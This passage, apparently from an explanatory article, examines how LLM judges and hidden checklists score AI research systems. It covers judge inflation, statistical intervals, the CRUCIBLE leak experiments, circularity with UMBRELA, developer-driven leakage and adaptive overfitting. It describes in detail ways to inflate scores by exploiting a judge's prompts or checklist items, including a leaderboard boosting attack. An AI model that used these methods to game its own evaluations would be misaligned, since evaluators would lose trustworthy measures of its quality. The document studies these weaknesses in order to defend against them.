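| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.6 | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 6.3 | 90.4% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 0.5 | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 3.5 | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 36.1 | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% | 29.5 |

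The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100, apart from rounding. The false positive percentage minus the false negative percentage is how much a judge inflates recall over the whole set of items. GPT-5 inflates it by 1.4 percentage points on medical items, and GPT-4o-mini by 15.4 on science items.

A grader's rate of agreement with the panel doesn't fully show how much it inflates recall. On medical items, GPT-5-mini agrees with the panel slightly more often than GPT-OSS-20B does, but it inflates recall by 6.3 points, compared with 0.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's errors nearly cancel out on average, though an individual report can still get the wrong score.

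Inflation would matter less if every system gained equally from it, but a weak report offers more missing items for the judge to credit by mistake. Suppose a judge credits a share *f* of the missing items and overlooks a share *m* of the covered ones. A report with a true recall of *p* then has an expected score of

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + p(1-m-f)$$

If *f* is 25 per cent and *m* is 10 per cent, true recalls of 40 and 60 per cent are measured as 51 and 64 per cent. The judge's errors raise both scores and reduce the gap between them from 20 points to 13.

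Mahmoud and colleagues also examined 53,447 items that a judge had credited during their training runs although all three panel members rejected them. They divide these errors into three kinds:

- In 36.0 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a compound item. For example, a judge might credit "States the jury's award and that the court reduced it" to a report that gives only the award.
- In 34.6 per cent, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. A report might say that Bayer challenged the award, and the judge might infer that the court reduced it.
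- In 29.4 per cent, the judge matched the item too loosely, for instance by accepting the award in a different Roundup case.

The proportions of error types hardly changed during training and were similar for a weak and a strong judge, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. One model described these errors and another sorted them, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In the largest subtype, 32.9 per cent of the total, the item required two things and the answer supplied only one. This is another reason to split compound items before the checklist is final.

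### When judges agree with each other

Lin found that the choice of judge makes little difference, which seems to contradict the 15 points that GPT-4o-mini adds in the table above. Six cheap judge configurations from the GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 model families graded the same exam answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 per cent of the variance in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2 per cent. More expensive judges gave nearly the same marks.

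This is partly because examination boards publish official answers to most of these questions. A judge with the official answer only has to compare two texts. Lin removed the detailed grading criteria for 12 questions but kept any official answers, and the judges remained as consistent as before. When Lin removed the official answers too, a measure of their consistency fell from 0.89 to 0.63 and scores rose by 7 points. A judge using a checklist item that only names a topic also has no answer to compare the report with.

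The judges and answers also differed. Lin's cheap judges are much newer than GPT-4o-mini, and the better judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' table are also close to each other. The examination answers from the six configurations averaged between 79 and 93 per cent, so the judges had few missing items to credit by mistake. The answers in the other experiment came from a small model and missed most of their items.

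A share of variance can also make judges look more interchangeable than they are, because it depends on how much the answers differ. Lin's 95.6 per cent includes differences between easy and hard questions, which don't help to compare two systems on the same question. On six questions without published criteria, the judges disagreed by about as many points as on questions with detailed criteria, but the answers had nearly equal scores and the consistency measure was only 0.47. Research systems often have similar scores, so small differences between judges can change how the systems rank.

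Neither experiment shows that the judges' verdicts were correct. No human marker graded the examination answers. In the other experiment, the three panel members agreed with each other on 95 to 97 per cent of verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared them with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members scored between 0.79 and 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.75. These scores aren't directly comparable with the agreement percentages, but models from different companies may well share mistakes that a panel of models can't reveal.

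Biology offers a stricter test because some conclusions can be checked automatically. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents raw data on the position and activity of cells in tissue and asked them to reach a specific scientific conclusion. A program checked whether the final answer was correct. Four model judges separately used a checklist of important steps to score how each agent had worked.

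The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.24 with the program's verdict. Successful attempts had an average checklist score of 72 per cent, against 46 per cent for failures. In 79 per cent of all possible pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher checklist score. The correlation with the verdict is low partly because only 47 of 792 attempts succeeded. With the same gap and spread of scores but equal numbers of successes and failures, it would be nearly twice as high.

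Even so, about two-thirds of the attempts in the top tenth by checklist score had failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most correct answers, with 8 in 72 attempts, but its checklist scores averaged 47 per cent. GPT-5.4 averaged about 63 per cent with half as many correct answers. Some mismatch is to be expected, because good work can end in a wrong conclusion and a strict program may reject a defensible one. These checklists also covered steps in an analysis, whereas a research checklist covers facts in a report. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between judges as proof that a score measures what the reader cares about.

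### Putting an interval on the average

Suppose a system's average recall is 50 per cent over 19 requests with 14 items each. It is tempting to treat this as 266 independent tests, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{266}} = 0.031$$

That gives a 95 per cent interval of about 6 points either way. But items on the same request are related, because a system that finds the right court documents may cover five items at once, and one that misunderstands the request may miss them all.

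The solution is to calculate recall separately for each request and treat the 19 results as the data. If they have a standard deviation *s* of 20 points, the standard error is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{19}} = 4.6 \text{ points}$$

With only 19 requests, the multiplier should come from the *t* distribution, which gives 2.10 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is therefore 9.6 points either way, from about 40 to 60 per cent. The standard error in the earlier polling example was smaller, at about 3 points, because it accounted only for chance in which facts reached the list.

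Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can understate the uncertainty in a score, as Diks and colleagues' figures show. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, was correct in 8 of 72 attempts (11.1 per cent), with three attempts at each of 24 tasks. It succeeded every time on two tasks, once on each of two others, and never on the remaining 20. Diks and colleagues give an interval from 5.7 to 20.4 per cent, but note that it ignores the grouping of attempts by task. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points if the attempts are treated as independent, and 5.9 if it is calculated from the 24 task averages.

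Longer checklists help less than one might expect. If any two items on the same request have a correlation of ρ, then *m* items provide as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent items. In the example with 19 requests, ρ is a little under 0.1. At that level, 14 items are worth about six independent ones, and the 306 items of an average *DRBench Pro* request are worth only about ten. An evaluator with money for more items would usually do better to spend it on more requests.

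Repeated attempts have a similar limit, because they average out luck in individual attempts but don't add any problems. Wang and colleagues ran each model 30 times on their 60 research problems, and GPT-5.2 had a pass rate of 25 per cent. If it always solved the same 15 problems and failed the other 45, the standard error would be 5.6 percentage points whether it was run once or 30 times.

Scores near 0 or 100 per cent need another method, because the simple interval can extend past the end of the scale. A common choice is the cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws 19 requests at random from the original 19, allowing repeats, and calculates their average score. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages. Drawing whole requests keeps related items together. With few requests, the range tends to be too narrow.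 If scores are roughly normal, it would be about 9 per cent narrower than the interval from the *t* distribution for 19 requests, and about 37 per cent narrower for five.

Such intervals don't correct for a biased judge. If GPT-4o-mini inflates every score by 15 points, adding requests only makes the estimate of the inflated score more precise. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the system because it did well on these same requests.

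When two systems answer the same requests, the evaluator should subtract one system's recall from the other's on each request and compute the confidence interval for the average difference. Hard requests lower both scores, so the differences usually vary less than the scores. If the differences have a standard deviation of 12 points over 19 requests, the interval is 5.8 points either way. A 7-point lead would then be distinguishable from zero, even though the systems' separate intervals, each 9.6 points either way, would overlap.

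## How much does a system gain from knowing the checklist?

A research system that has the whole checklist can score almost 100 per cent. Dietz and colleagues showed this in *Insider Knowledge* by giving the research system CRUCIBLE several kinds of information about how the judge would grade its reports. CRUCIBLE, whose designers knew the grading method, scored 16 to 100 per cent higher than systems built for other purposes. Giving it the judge's prompts raised its citation scores by 18 to 33 per cent, and giving it the checklist items raised its recall by 44 to 59 per cent. These are relative gains, so a rise from 50 to 75 per cent counts as a 50 per cent gain. It is less clear how much better the reports became for a reader.

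### How CRUCIBLE writes a report

CRUCIBLE works from a checklist that it makes for itself. It handles each NeuCLIR request in four steps:

1. It drafts questions. A language model summarises a set of retrieved documents with the request in mind, then writes questions and answers from the summaries. CRUCIBLE merges questions that mean the same thing, ranks the rest and keeps the best 20.
2. It retrieves documents to answer them. The main experiment used the top 20 results from PLAID-X, a multilingual search engine that NeuCLIR's organisers provided.
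3. It extracts sentences. For each question, the model looks for a passage that supports the answer and condenses it into one self-contained sentence.
4. It assembles the report. CRUCIBLE takes the sentences in which the model had most confidence, up to 1, 5 or 20 per question depending on the length limit, and cites the source of each.

AutoARGUE, the judge, looks for answers to the checklist's questions and checks the citations in a very similar way. Both programs also ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The handwritten checklist was therefore the main independent part of the test.

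Dietz and colleagues compared CRUCIBLE with three other systems. GPTResearcher is an open-source program that has a language model write the report from the top search results. GINGER groups passages by topic and summarises the groups. Its designers built it for a different TREC task with different grading. BulletPoints, which extracts facts and groups them, was among the best systems in the 2024 NeuCLIR task.

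| System | Recall | Relevant sentences | Citation support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUCIBLE | 58.4% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| CRUCIBLE with the judge's prompts | 56.2% | 82.6% | 93.2% |
| BulletPoints | 50.8% | 46.8% | 83.5% |
| GINGER with GPT-4o | 23.0% | 21.9% | 45.0% |
| GPTResearcher | 17.7% | 26.5% | 57.1% |
| GINGER with Llama | 16.7% | 12.7% | 43.8% |

These figures come from *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets*, in which Dietz and colleagues describe CRUCIBLE. By then they had fixed a bug that left some instructions out of its extraction prompt. The percentage gains in *Insider Knowledge* come from runs with the bug, so they don't match the table exactly.

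### Knowing how the grading works

The gains of 16 to 100 per cent come from comparing CRUCIBLE with systems whose designers knew less about AutoARGUE, or nothing. These comparisons are the weakest evidence in the paper, because the systems differ in much more than what their designers knew. GINGER, for example, doesn't produce citations. Dietz and colleagues had to attach a document to each of its summaries, so its citation score partly measures how well they chose the documents. BulletPoints was an entry in the NeuCLIR task, and its designers could read how the organisers would grade it, but CRUCIBLE still had higher recall.

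A fairer test would give two teams the same system to improve and tell only one of them about the grading measures. Until someone does this, the figures show how much better a purpose-built system can do, but we can't tell how much of the gain comes from knowing the measures and how much from good design.

Knowing the general method isn't a leak if the organisers publish it for everyone. It can still make scores misleading, because developers may neglect whatever the judge doesn't measure. CRUCIBLE orders its sentences by the importance of the questions they answer, with no transitions or argument. Dietz and colleagues maintain that the order doesn't affect readability because each sentence makes sense by itself. A reader who wanted an explanation of the Roundup litigation might disagree, but the order wouldn't change recall or citation support.

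### Knowing the judge's prompts

Dietz and colleagues simulated a leak of the prompts by adding two filters between the third and fourth steps. One used AutoARGUE's citation prompt to discard sentences that their sources did not support. The other used AutoARGUE's matching prompt to discard sentences that did not answer CRUCIBLE's own question. Neither filter had access to the real checklist.

The citation filter alone raised citation support by 18 to 20 per cent. Adding the second filter, which checked whether the source passage answered the question, increased the gain to 24 to 33 per cent. Checklist items covered per sentence rose by 11 per cent in short reports, 33 per cent in medium ones and 140 per cent in long ones. Recall usually fell, since a filter can only remove sentences. In the corrected results, citation support rose from 59.5 to 93.2 per cent while recall fell by about 2 points.

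Some of this improvement could be real, because a filter that removes unsupported sentences makes a report more reliable. But the judge exaggerates the improvement. Suppose that sources support a share *q* of the sentences, and that the judge wrongly rejects a share *m* of the supported sentences and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same sentence, every sentence that survives the filter will pass the test, and measured support will be 100 per cent. True support will be

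$$\frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m)+(1-q)f}$$

With *q* at 60 per cent, *m* at 10 per cent and *f* at 25 per cent, the filter raises true support from 60 to 84 per cent and measured support from 64 to 100 per cent. For a much worse system, with *q* at 30 per cent, the filter raises true support to only 61 per cent, but measured support still reaches 100 per cent, so the judge's scores no longer distinguish the two systems.

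Dietz and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they entered CRUCIBLE in TREC 2025. In RAGTIME, the successor to the NeuCLIR report task, the citation filter raised automatic citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, where people checked the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. They conclude that their filter exposed a weakness in the automatic judge. However, the two tracks used different requests and measures, which could explain some of the difference.

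RAGTIME's results allow a closer comparison because people and AutoARGUE graded the same reports. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) lists ten CRUCIBLE entries. Eight scored 0.92 to 0.96 for citation support with AutoARGUE, but only 0.52 to 0.64 with human assessors. About a third of the "human" verdicts came from GPT-5 mini, which filled in for assessors after an error in distributing the work.

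This is weaker evidence of circularity than it looks, because other teams' scores also fell under human assessment. One of their entries fell from 0.93 to 0.51, and another from 0.73 to 0.31. The human assessors were stricter with everyone, partly because they required each cited document to support the whole sentence. CRUCIBLE also had the four highest human scores for citation support in the track, so its lead did not come only from the automatic judge.

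The filter seems to have helped less than AutoARGUE indicated. One CRUCIBLE entry had an automatic score of 0.827, which matches the 0.83 that Dietz and colleagues give for the unfiltered version. If the entry is that version, its closest filtered counterpart scored 12 points higher with AutoARGUE and 5 points higher with the human assessors. This fits the formula above, in which the filter produces a real improvement that the judge's scores overstate.

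### Knowing the items

In the most serious simulated leak, Dietz and colleagues skipped CRUCIBLE's first step and gave it NIST's checklist instead of its own questions. Recall rose by 44 to 59 per cent. When CRUCIBLE also had the judge's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 for recall, relevant sentences, citation support and items covered per sentence.

CRUCIBLE still had to find a source for every sentence, so its near-perfect scores suggest that the documents it retrieved already contained most of the facts on the checklist. Its main difficulty seems to have been deciding which facts to include, which is what a hidden checklist tests. But NIST's items contain accepted answers as well as questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much CRUCIBLE would have gained from the questions alone.

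The experiment also simulates the worst case. In practice, a developer might remember a few items or see part of a list. Suppose a system covers every item its developer has seen, and covers the others at its usual rate *p*. If the developer has seen a share *s* of the items, its recall is

$$s + (1-s)p$$

If *p* is 58 per cent, a system that saw a quarter of the checklist items would raise its recall by about 10 points. That is more than CRUCIBLE's lead over BulletPoints, the next-best system in the table, which is less than 8 points.

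Nineteen requests are enough to detect gains as large as those from the full checklist, but are less reliable for small ones, such as the rise of 3 to 7 per cent in relevant sentences from the prompt filters. The choice of judge matters more, because AutoARGUE used one language model throughout, the same one that wrote CRUCIBLE's sentences, and no human graded the reports. A different judge might have given lower scores, although the increase in recall is probably too large to be explained only by using the same model as writer and judge.

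Dietz and colleagues themselves compared two reports on the Roundup lawsuits, one from the basic system and one from the version with both the items and the prompts. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. Some valued the basic report's wide range of figures on pending cases, lost cases and settlements. The other report named the parties more clearly, and one team member found its citations more trustworthy. A comparison of two reports by the system's own developers can't settle the matter, but they would probably have agreed more if the near-perfect scores had come with an equally large improvement in quality.

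### Telling a model what it missed

A diagnostic in *RuACT* (2026), a paper from researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei, measures the effect of revealing one checklist item at a time. The researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answer each of a set of medical questions eight times. They then chose 100 items that all eight answers had failed and had the model answer again. With the ordinary prompt, 1.13 per cent of the new answers satisfied the item, compared with 91.25 per cent when the prompt included the item.

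Generic instructions raised the rate to only 3.38 per cent, so encouragement alone does not explain the result. The generic instructions differed in length from the items, but this difference is unlikely to explain an 88-point gap. Trying more often also helped little, since 64 ordinary attempts in a related test produced at least one satisfactory answer for only 21 per cent of the missed items.

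The diagnostic shows that the model could include a point once it was told what the judge would check for, but not that it would have included the point otherwise. In some cases, the model may not have been able to supply the fact at all. One question in the same collection describes a man with dangerously high levels of ammonia in his blood and asks how his disease is inherited. An item on its checklist requires the answer to identify the pattern as X-linked recessive. None of the untrained model's eight answers did so, but any model that is given the item can copy the answer from it. By contrast, a system given a leaked NeuCLIR question such as "How much did the court order Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson?" still has to find the sum.

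The jump from 1 to 91 per cent applies only to items that the model had consistently missed. In a separate training run, about a quarter of the items were of this kind. If a research checklist had the same share, and revealing each missed item helped as much as it did for these 100, recall would rise by about 23 percentage points. Revealing several items at once may work less well, since an answer can gain the requested items and lose others. A language model also judged the answers. Larger writing models may miss fewer items and so gain less.

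### Guessing the items without a leak

A system can match checklist items without anyone having seen the checklist, as CRUCIBLE did with the question about Johnson's award. Some overlap is inevitable when people and models read the same sources for the same request.

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes checklists from retrieved documents, by a procedure much like CRUCIBLE's first step. The paper compares the program's items with human-written ones for a NeuCLIR request about the Murchison meteorite. Only two of the ten human items had a clear match. For example, the program's list had "Where did the Murchison meteorite fall in 1969?" and the assessors' list had "Where did the Murchison meteorite make landfall?" The other eight pairs were on related subjects but had different answers or scope. This is only one request, and exact matches understate the advantage,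 because a sentence written for one question may also answer another.

This kind of guessing is legitimate. Lawrie and colleagues even planned a separate task for RAGTIME 2026 in which systems submit the questions a good report should answer, and assessors count how many match their own.

When a language model drafted the checklist, the overlap may instead arise because a system that runs on a similar model tends to choose the same facts, whether or not a reader would want them. For this reason, Dietz would let a model help word the items but not propose them.

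Li and colleagues tested this with 59 RAGTIME entries, ten of which used CRUCIBLE. They made one version of the checklist with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another with Llama, the model behind CRUCIBLE. They then compared each ranking with the one from a human-written checklist, using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here *C* is the number of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, and *D* is the number in opposite order. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means half the pairs are reversed. The Claude checklist had a tau of 0.734, which means about 13 per cent of pairs were reversed. The Llama checklist had a tau of 0.319, with about 34 per cent reversed. On the Llama checklist, the CRUCIBLE entries formed a separate cluster with inflated scores.

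Li and colleagues attribute most of the difference to circularity, but some of their other results make this less certain. When they repeated the comparison with one entry per team, which left at most one CRUCIBLE entry among 12, the Llama checklist's tau rose to 0.485, compared with 0.748 for the Claude checklist. Llama's items therefore seem to have been worse for other reasons too, and Li and colleagues found them less tailored to the requester. The two machine-made checklists agreed equally well overall, at 0.505, with the ranking produced when people both wrote the items and did the grading, though the Claude checklist was better at ordering the top systems.

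A stronger test would be to run CRUCIBLE on both models and grade each version with both checklists. Li and colleagues expect a Claude version of CRUCIBLE to get inflated scores on the Claude checklist, but they did not test this.

### When every system uses the judge

The clearest case of circularity comes from search engines. In 2024, TREC ran a task in which systems ranked 100 passages for each of 301 queries. Its organisers used UMBRELA (*UMBRELA*, 2024), a program that has a language model grade how relevant a passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared its grades with those of human assessors. The human assessors were stricter, but the two sets of grades put the 75 entries in nearly the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.89). Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace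 human assessors for ranking entries.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested what would happen if the systems used UMBRELA too. They reordered each entry's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then ranked the new versions twice, once with UMBRELA and once with the human grades. Among the top 60 systems, tau fell from about 0.84 to 0.63, so the share of reversed pairs rose from 8 to 18 per cent. The usual comparison with 0.89 overstates the drop, because that figure includes 15 weak systems that are easy to rank.

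After the change, tau was 0.38 among the top ten systems and −0.40 among the top five, where the two rankings disagreed on most pairs. Reordering also made the systems more alike, and people had graded only 27 of the queries. Small differences are hard to rank even with an unbiased judge, which could account for some of the fall in tau but can't explain the inflated scores. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

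One entry in the original task had already exploited this weakness on purpose. Clarke's team collected the top results from 15 searches and had GPT-4o rank them with a published grading prompt. Their entry came fifth when UMBRELA did the grading and 28th when people did. The team needed only a model and a prompt that behaved similarly to the judge, not the judge's exact output.

Clarke and Dietz also argue more generally that a program that grades passages for relevance can also rank them, so such a judge is itself a search system. If its grades define the correct answer, the best possible system is a copy of the judge, and a system that is better than the judge loses points wherever the two disagree. A human-written checklist partly avoids this problem in report grading, because the model only has to decide whether a report contains a given fact, but the problem returns if a model also writes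 the checklist.

### Which gains are real?

The same experiment also provides the best evidence for the other side, because reordering with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' scores from human assessors too. Clarke's team had also entered a simpler system that reordered the organisers' standard search results with a similar prompt, which moved them from ninth to fourth place in the human ranking. Language models are good at recognising relevant passages, so a search engine that uses one to check its results gives people better results.

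Dietz and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep a technique borrowed from evaluation if people can confirm its gains, and treat unconfirmed gains as evidence of a fault in the judge. By that standard, CRUCIBLE's citation filter seems worth keeping. When Dietz and colleagues inspected the results, they found that most of the original citations had not been wrong, and that the filter had favoured sentences whose sources stated the point clearly. That helps a reader who wants to check a claim, though the improvement is less impressive than the rise from 59.5 to 93.2 per cent suggests.

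A technique can improve a system and ruin the test at the same time. Once a developer has used the judge to choose sentences, the judge's score for those sentences is weak evidence of how good they are. Measuring the improvement then requires human assessors, or at least a different model and different prompts. Human assessors also make mistakes, and Upadhyay and colleagues found cases where they themselves agreed more with UMBRELA than with NIST's assessors. But people's mistakes are less likely to match the system's.

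A better judge can't solve the problem of leaked checklist items. When CRUCIBLE has the checklist, its reports do contain the listed facts, and a human assessor would presumably confirm most of them.

To test whether knowing some checklist items helps a system beyond those items, one could split each checklist at random, give the system one half, and measure its recall on the other. Recall on the hidden half would rise if the known items helped the system infer something about what the requester wanted, and fall if they crowded out other useful facts, which is likely under a strict length limit. Dietz and colleagues gave CRUCIBLE the whole list, so no items remained for this test.

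## How does the checklist leak through the people who build the system?

In the previous section's experiment, Dietz and colleagues deliberately gave CRUCIBLE the whole checklist. In ordinary development, the checklist reaches a system gradually, as a developer repeatedly tests the system, looks at the results and changes something. Each change may be sensible, and nobody has to intend to pass on an answer, but after enough rounds the score can overstate how well the system would do on new requests.

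### One round of development

Suppose a developer tests a research system on 19 requests, each with a 12-item checklist. The Roundup report misses several items, including "States that the court later reduced the award." The developer responds with several changes:

| Step | What the developer does | What enters the system |
|---|---|---|
| Read the results | Sees that the report left out the reduction | Nothing yet |
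| Edit the prompt | Adds "Say what happened to each verdict afterwards" | A rule based on one item |
| Choose examples | Pastes in two high-scoring reports as models | The listed facts in those reports, and the assessors' taste |
| Change the search | Reads 50 documents instead of 20, because the missing fact was in the 37th | A setting that suits these requests |
| Keep a version | Tests several variants and keeps the one with the best recall | A choice that depends on the scores |

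Anyone who reads the prompt can see the new line. The example reports are harder to check, because a reviewer would have to compare them with every checklist. If an example answers one of the test requests, the facts on that request's checklist are now part of the system's instructions. The search setting contains no words from the checklist, so inspecting the system wouldn't reveal that someone changed the setting because of a missed item.

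In *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, Küpers (2026) plans for this problem in a test of translation between English and two languages of Namibia and Angola. Developers may study 420 of the 600 items while tuning their prompts. The other 180 will also be public, but developers must promise not to look at them. Küpers expects that if everyone tuned on the full set, prompts would fit those exact items and inflate the score. This is plausible, but Küpers does not measure the effect.

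### Copying, generalising and selecting

The developer could have copied the item by writing "Mention that the court reduced Dewayne Johnson's award." That line would satisfy one checklist item on one request and would not help with any other request.

The line about verdicts would also improve reports on other lawsuits, and teams can legitimately learn such general lessons from NeuCLIR's development requests. But a general rule still inflates the score on the request it came from, because the developer chose it to fit an item on that request's checklist.

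Suppose the developer writes one such rule for each of the 19 requests, and each rule adds one item to the report that inspired it. If each rule also adds an item on a share *r* of all other requests, the average gains in recall are

$$\text{on these requests: } \frac{1+18r}{12} \qquad \text{on new requests: } \frac{19r}{12}$$

With *r* at 2 per cent, recall rises by about 11 percentage points on the 19 requests and by about 3 on new ones. All 19 rules may look like good general advice, and the developer would have to run the system on new requests to find out how much of the gain carries over.

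Selecting on scores, as in the earlier example of the thirty prompts, can inflate the result even if the developer never reads an item.

### How much a score reveals

We can compare these routes by counting bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A report can cover from 0 to 12 items on a 12-item list, so its total score has 13 possible values and carries at most log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. Separate verdicts on the 12 items have 4,096 possible patterns and carry up to 12 bits.

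Both figures are upper limits. If a system has a 58 per cent chance of covering each item, independently of the others, the total carries about 2.8 bits and the verdicts about 11.8. Over 19 requests, a single overall average carries at most 7.8 bits, while the item verdicts carry up to 228. From the verdicts alone, the developer learns that the report missed item 9, but not what item 9 is. If the software also prints the item's text, the developer learns the missing fact, which the bit count does not include.

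A developer with unlimited attempts can recover much of this from total scores. If they delete one sentence from the Roundup report, grade it again, and recall falls by a twelfth, the sentence contained a listed fact that appeared nowhere else in the report. Repeating this for all 40 sentences would show which ones earn credit, apart from any errors by the judge. Averaging over all 19 requests makes this harder, since one item changes the average by only 0.4 percentage points, but a score reported to one decimal place would still show the change.

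Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why the number of bits of feedback matters. A developer who has received *k* bits could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of feedback, and so could have built at most that many systems in response. If each of those systems would have had a probability β of getting a badly misleading score had it been chosen in advance, the system the developer actually builds has a probability of at most 2ᵏβ.

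Suppose β is one in a million. After one total score from a 12-item list, the limit is 13 in a million, and after one set of item verdicts it is 0.4 per cent. After six totals, or two sets of verdicts, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. The score could still be right by then, because the limit allows for a developer who exploits all the information in the feedback. But further trust in the score has to come from knowing what the developer did with that feedback.

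### The best of 50 variants

Suppose 50 variants of a system are equally good, and their mean scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the 50 scores will be on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who reports the highest-scoring variant will claim an improvement of about 0.07, or 7 percentage points, that doesn't exist.

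| Variants tried | Expected best, in standard deviations | Inflation with noise of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 points |

The first ten variants do most of the damage. Going from 50 to 1,000 adds only 3 points.

Only noise that differs between variants affects which one is chosen. If the 19 requests happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together. In the earlier example of two systems, the differences in recall had a standard deviation of 12 points across requests. That implies independent noise of about 2 points in each system's average, so the top scorer among 50 such variants would score about 4 points too high. For variants that differ by a few words, the noise would probably be even smaller.

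Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average. If true quality varies as much as the noise does, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for each, the best score will be about 10 points above average, and about 5 of those points will reflect real quality. Choosing the variant with the best score is still a good way to improve the system, but it is a mistake to report the score used to choose it.

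Rerunning the winning variant on the same requests removes only some of the inflation in its score, because a rerun can't show whether the variant happens to suit those requests and checklist items.

### When each test depends on the last

Choosing one winner from a fixed batch is a mild form of adaptive overfitting. For scores between 0 and 1 on *n* independently drawn requests, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for *k* systems that the developer fixed beforehand:

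$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The formula requires about 185 requests for 95 per cent confidence that a single score is within 10 points of the truth. It requires about 380 for the same confidence that the scores of 50 fixed systems are all that close. Testing 50 times as many systems only roughly doubles the number of requests, because the number of requests grows with the logarithm of the number of systems.

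The bound no longer applies if the developer designs each system after seeing the previous scores. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the textbook solution of collecting fresh data whenever a new analysis depends on old results. With 50 systems, that would take about 19,000 requests. Dwork and colleagues also show that reusing the same data can give misleading results after only one adaptive step. An analyst who asks for enough averages can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset, then design a final question whose average in that dataset is far from the true average.

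A developer can do something similar without planning to. Suppose 50 prompt lines have no effect on average over new requests, but each shifts the mean score on these 19 requests by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point. The best single line adds about 1.1 points. If the developer tests each line separately and keeps the roughly 25 that helped, the combined gain is about 10 points, provided the effects add up, and none of it carries over to new requests. In practice, noise would hide many half-point effects, but a developer who makes dozens of small changes and keeps whatever seems to help is following this procedure.

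Blum and Hardt turn the idea into a deliberate "boosting attack" on competitions in which entrants predict hidden yes-or-no labels. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that get more than half the labels right, and predicts each label by majority vote among them. The final entry scores well on the labels used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on others. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains that the false gain after *i* rounds on *N* test examples can be of the order of $\sqrt{i/N}$, which grows much faster with the number of rounds than the gain from picking the single best guess.

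### The reusable holdout

The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues offers an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse a hidden test set many times. It borrows from differential privacy, a method that adds noise to answers so that no single data point affects them much. The analyst can see a training set, but can only consult the hidden set through these steps:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a system's accuracy.
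2. The algorithm calculates its average on the training set and on the hidden set.
3. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
4. Otherwise, it returns the hidden average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget *B*.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

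With probability at least 1 − β, all of up to *m* answers are within τ of the truth, as long as fewer than *B* of the submissions have overfitted the training set. The required size of the hidden set is of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

The number of questions *m* appears only inside logarithms, so an analyst can ask very many questions if few of them overfit. The guarantee assumes that the hidden examples are independent draws from one population, that each score is an average of values between 0 and 1, and that the analyst has no other access to the hidden set.

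Dwork and colleagues tested their algorithm, Thresholdout, on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could truly predict more than 50 per cent of the labels. The simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary hidden set, the classifier's measured accuracy was over 63 per cent. Thresholdout prevented this. In a second experiment, where the data contained some real patterns, Thresholdout still let the analyst find them.

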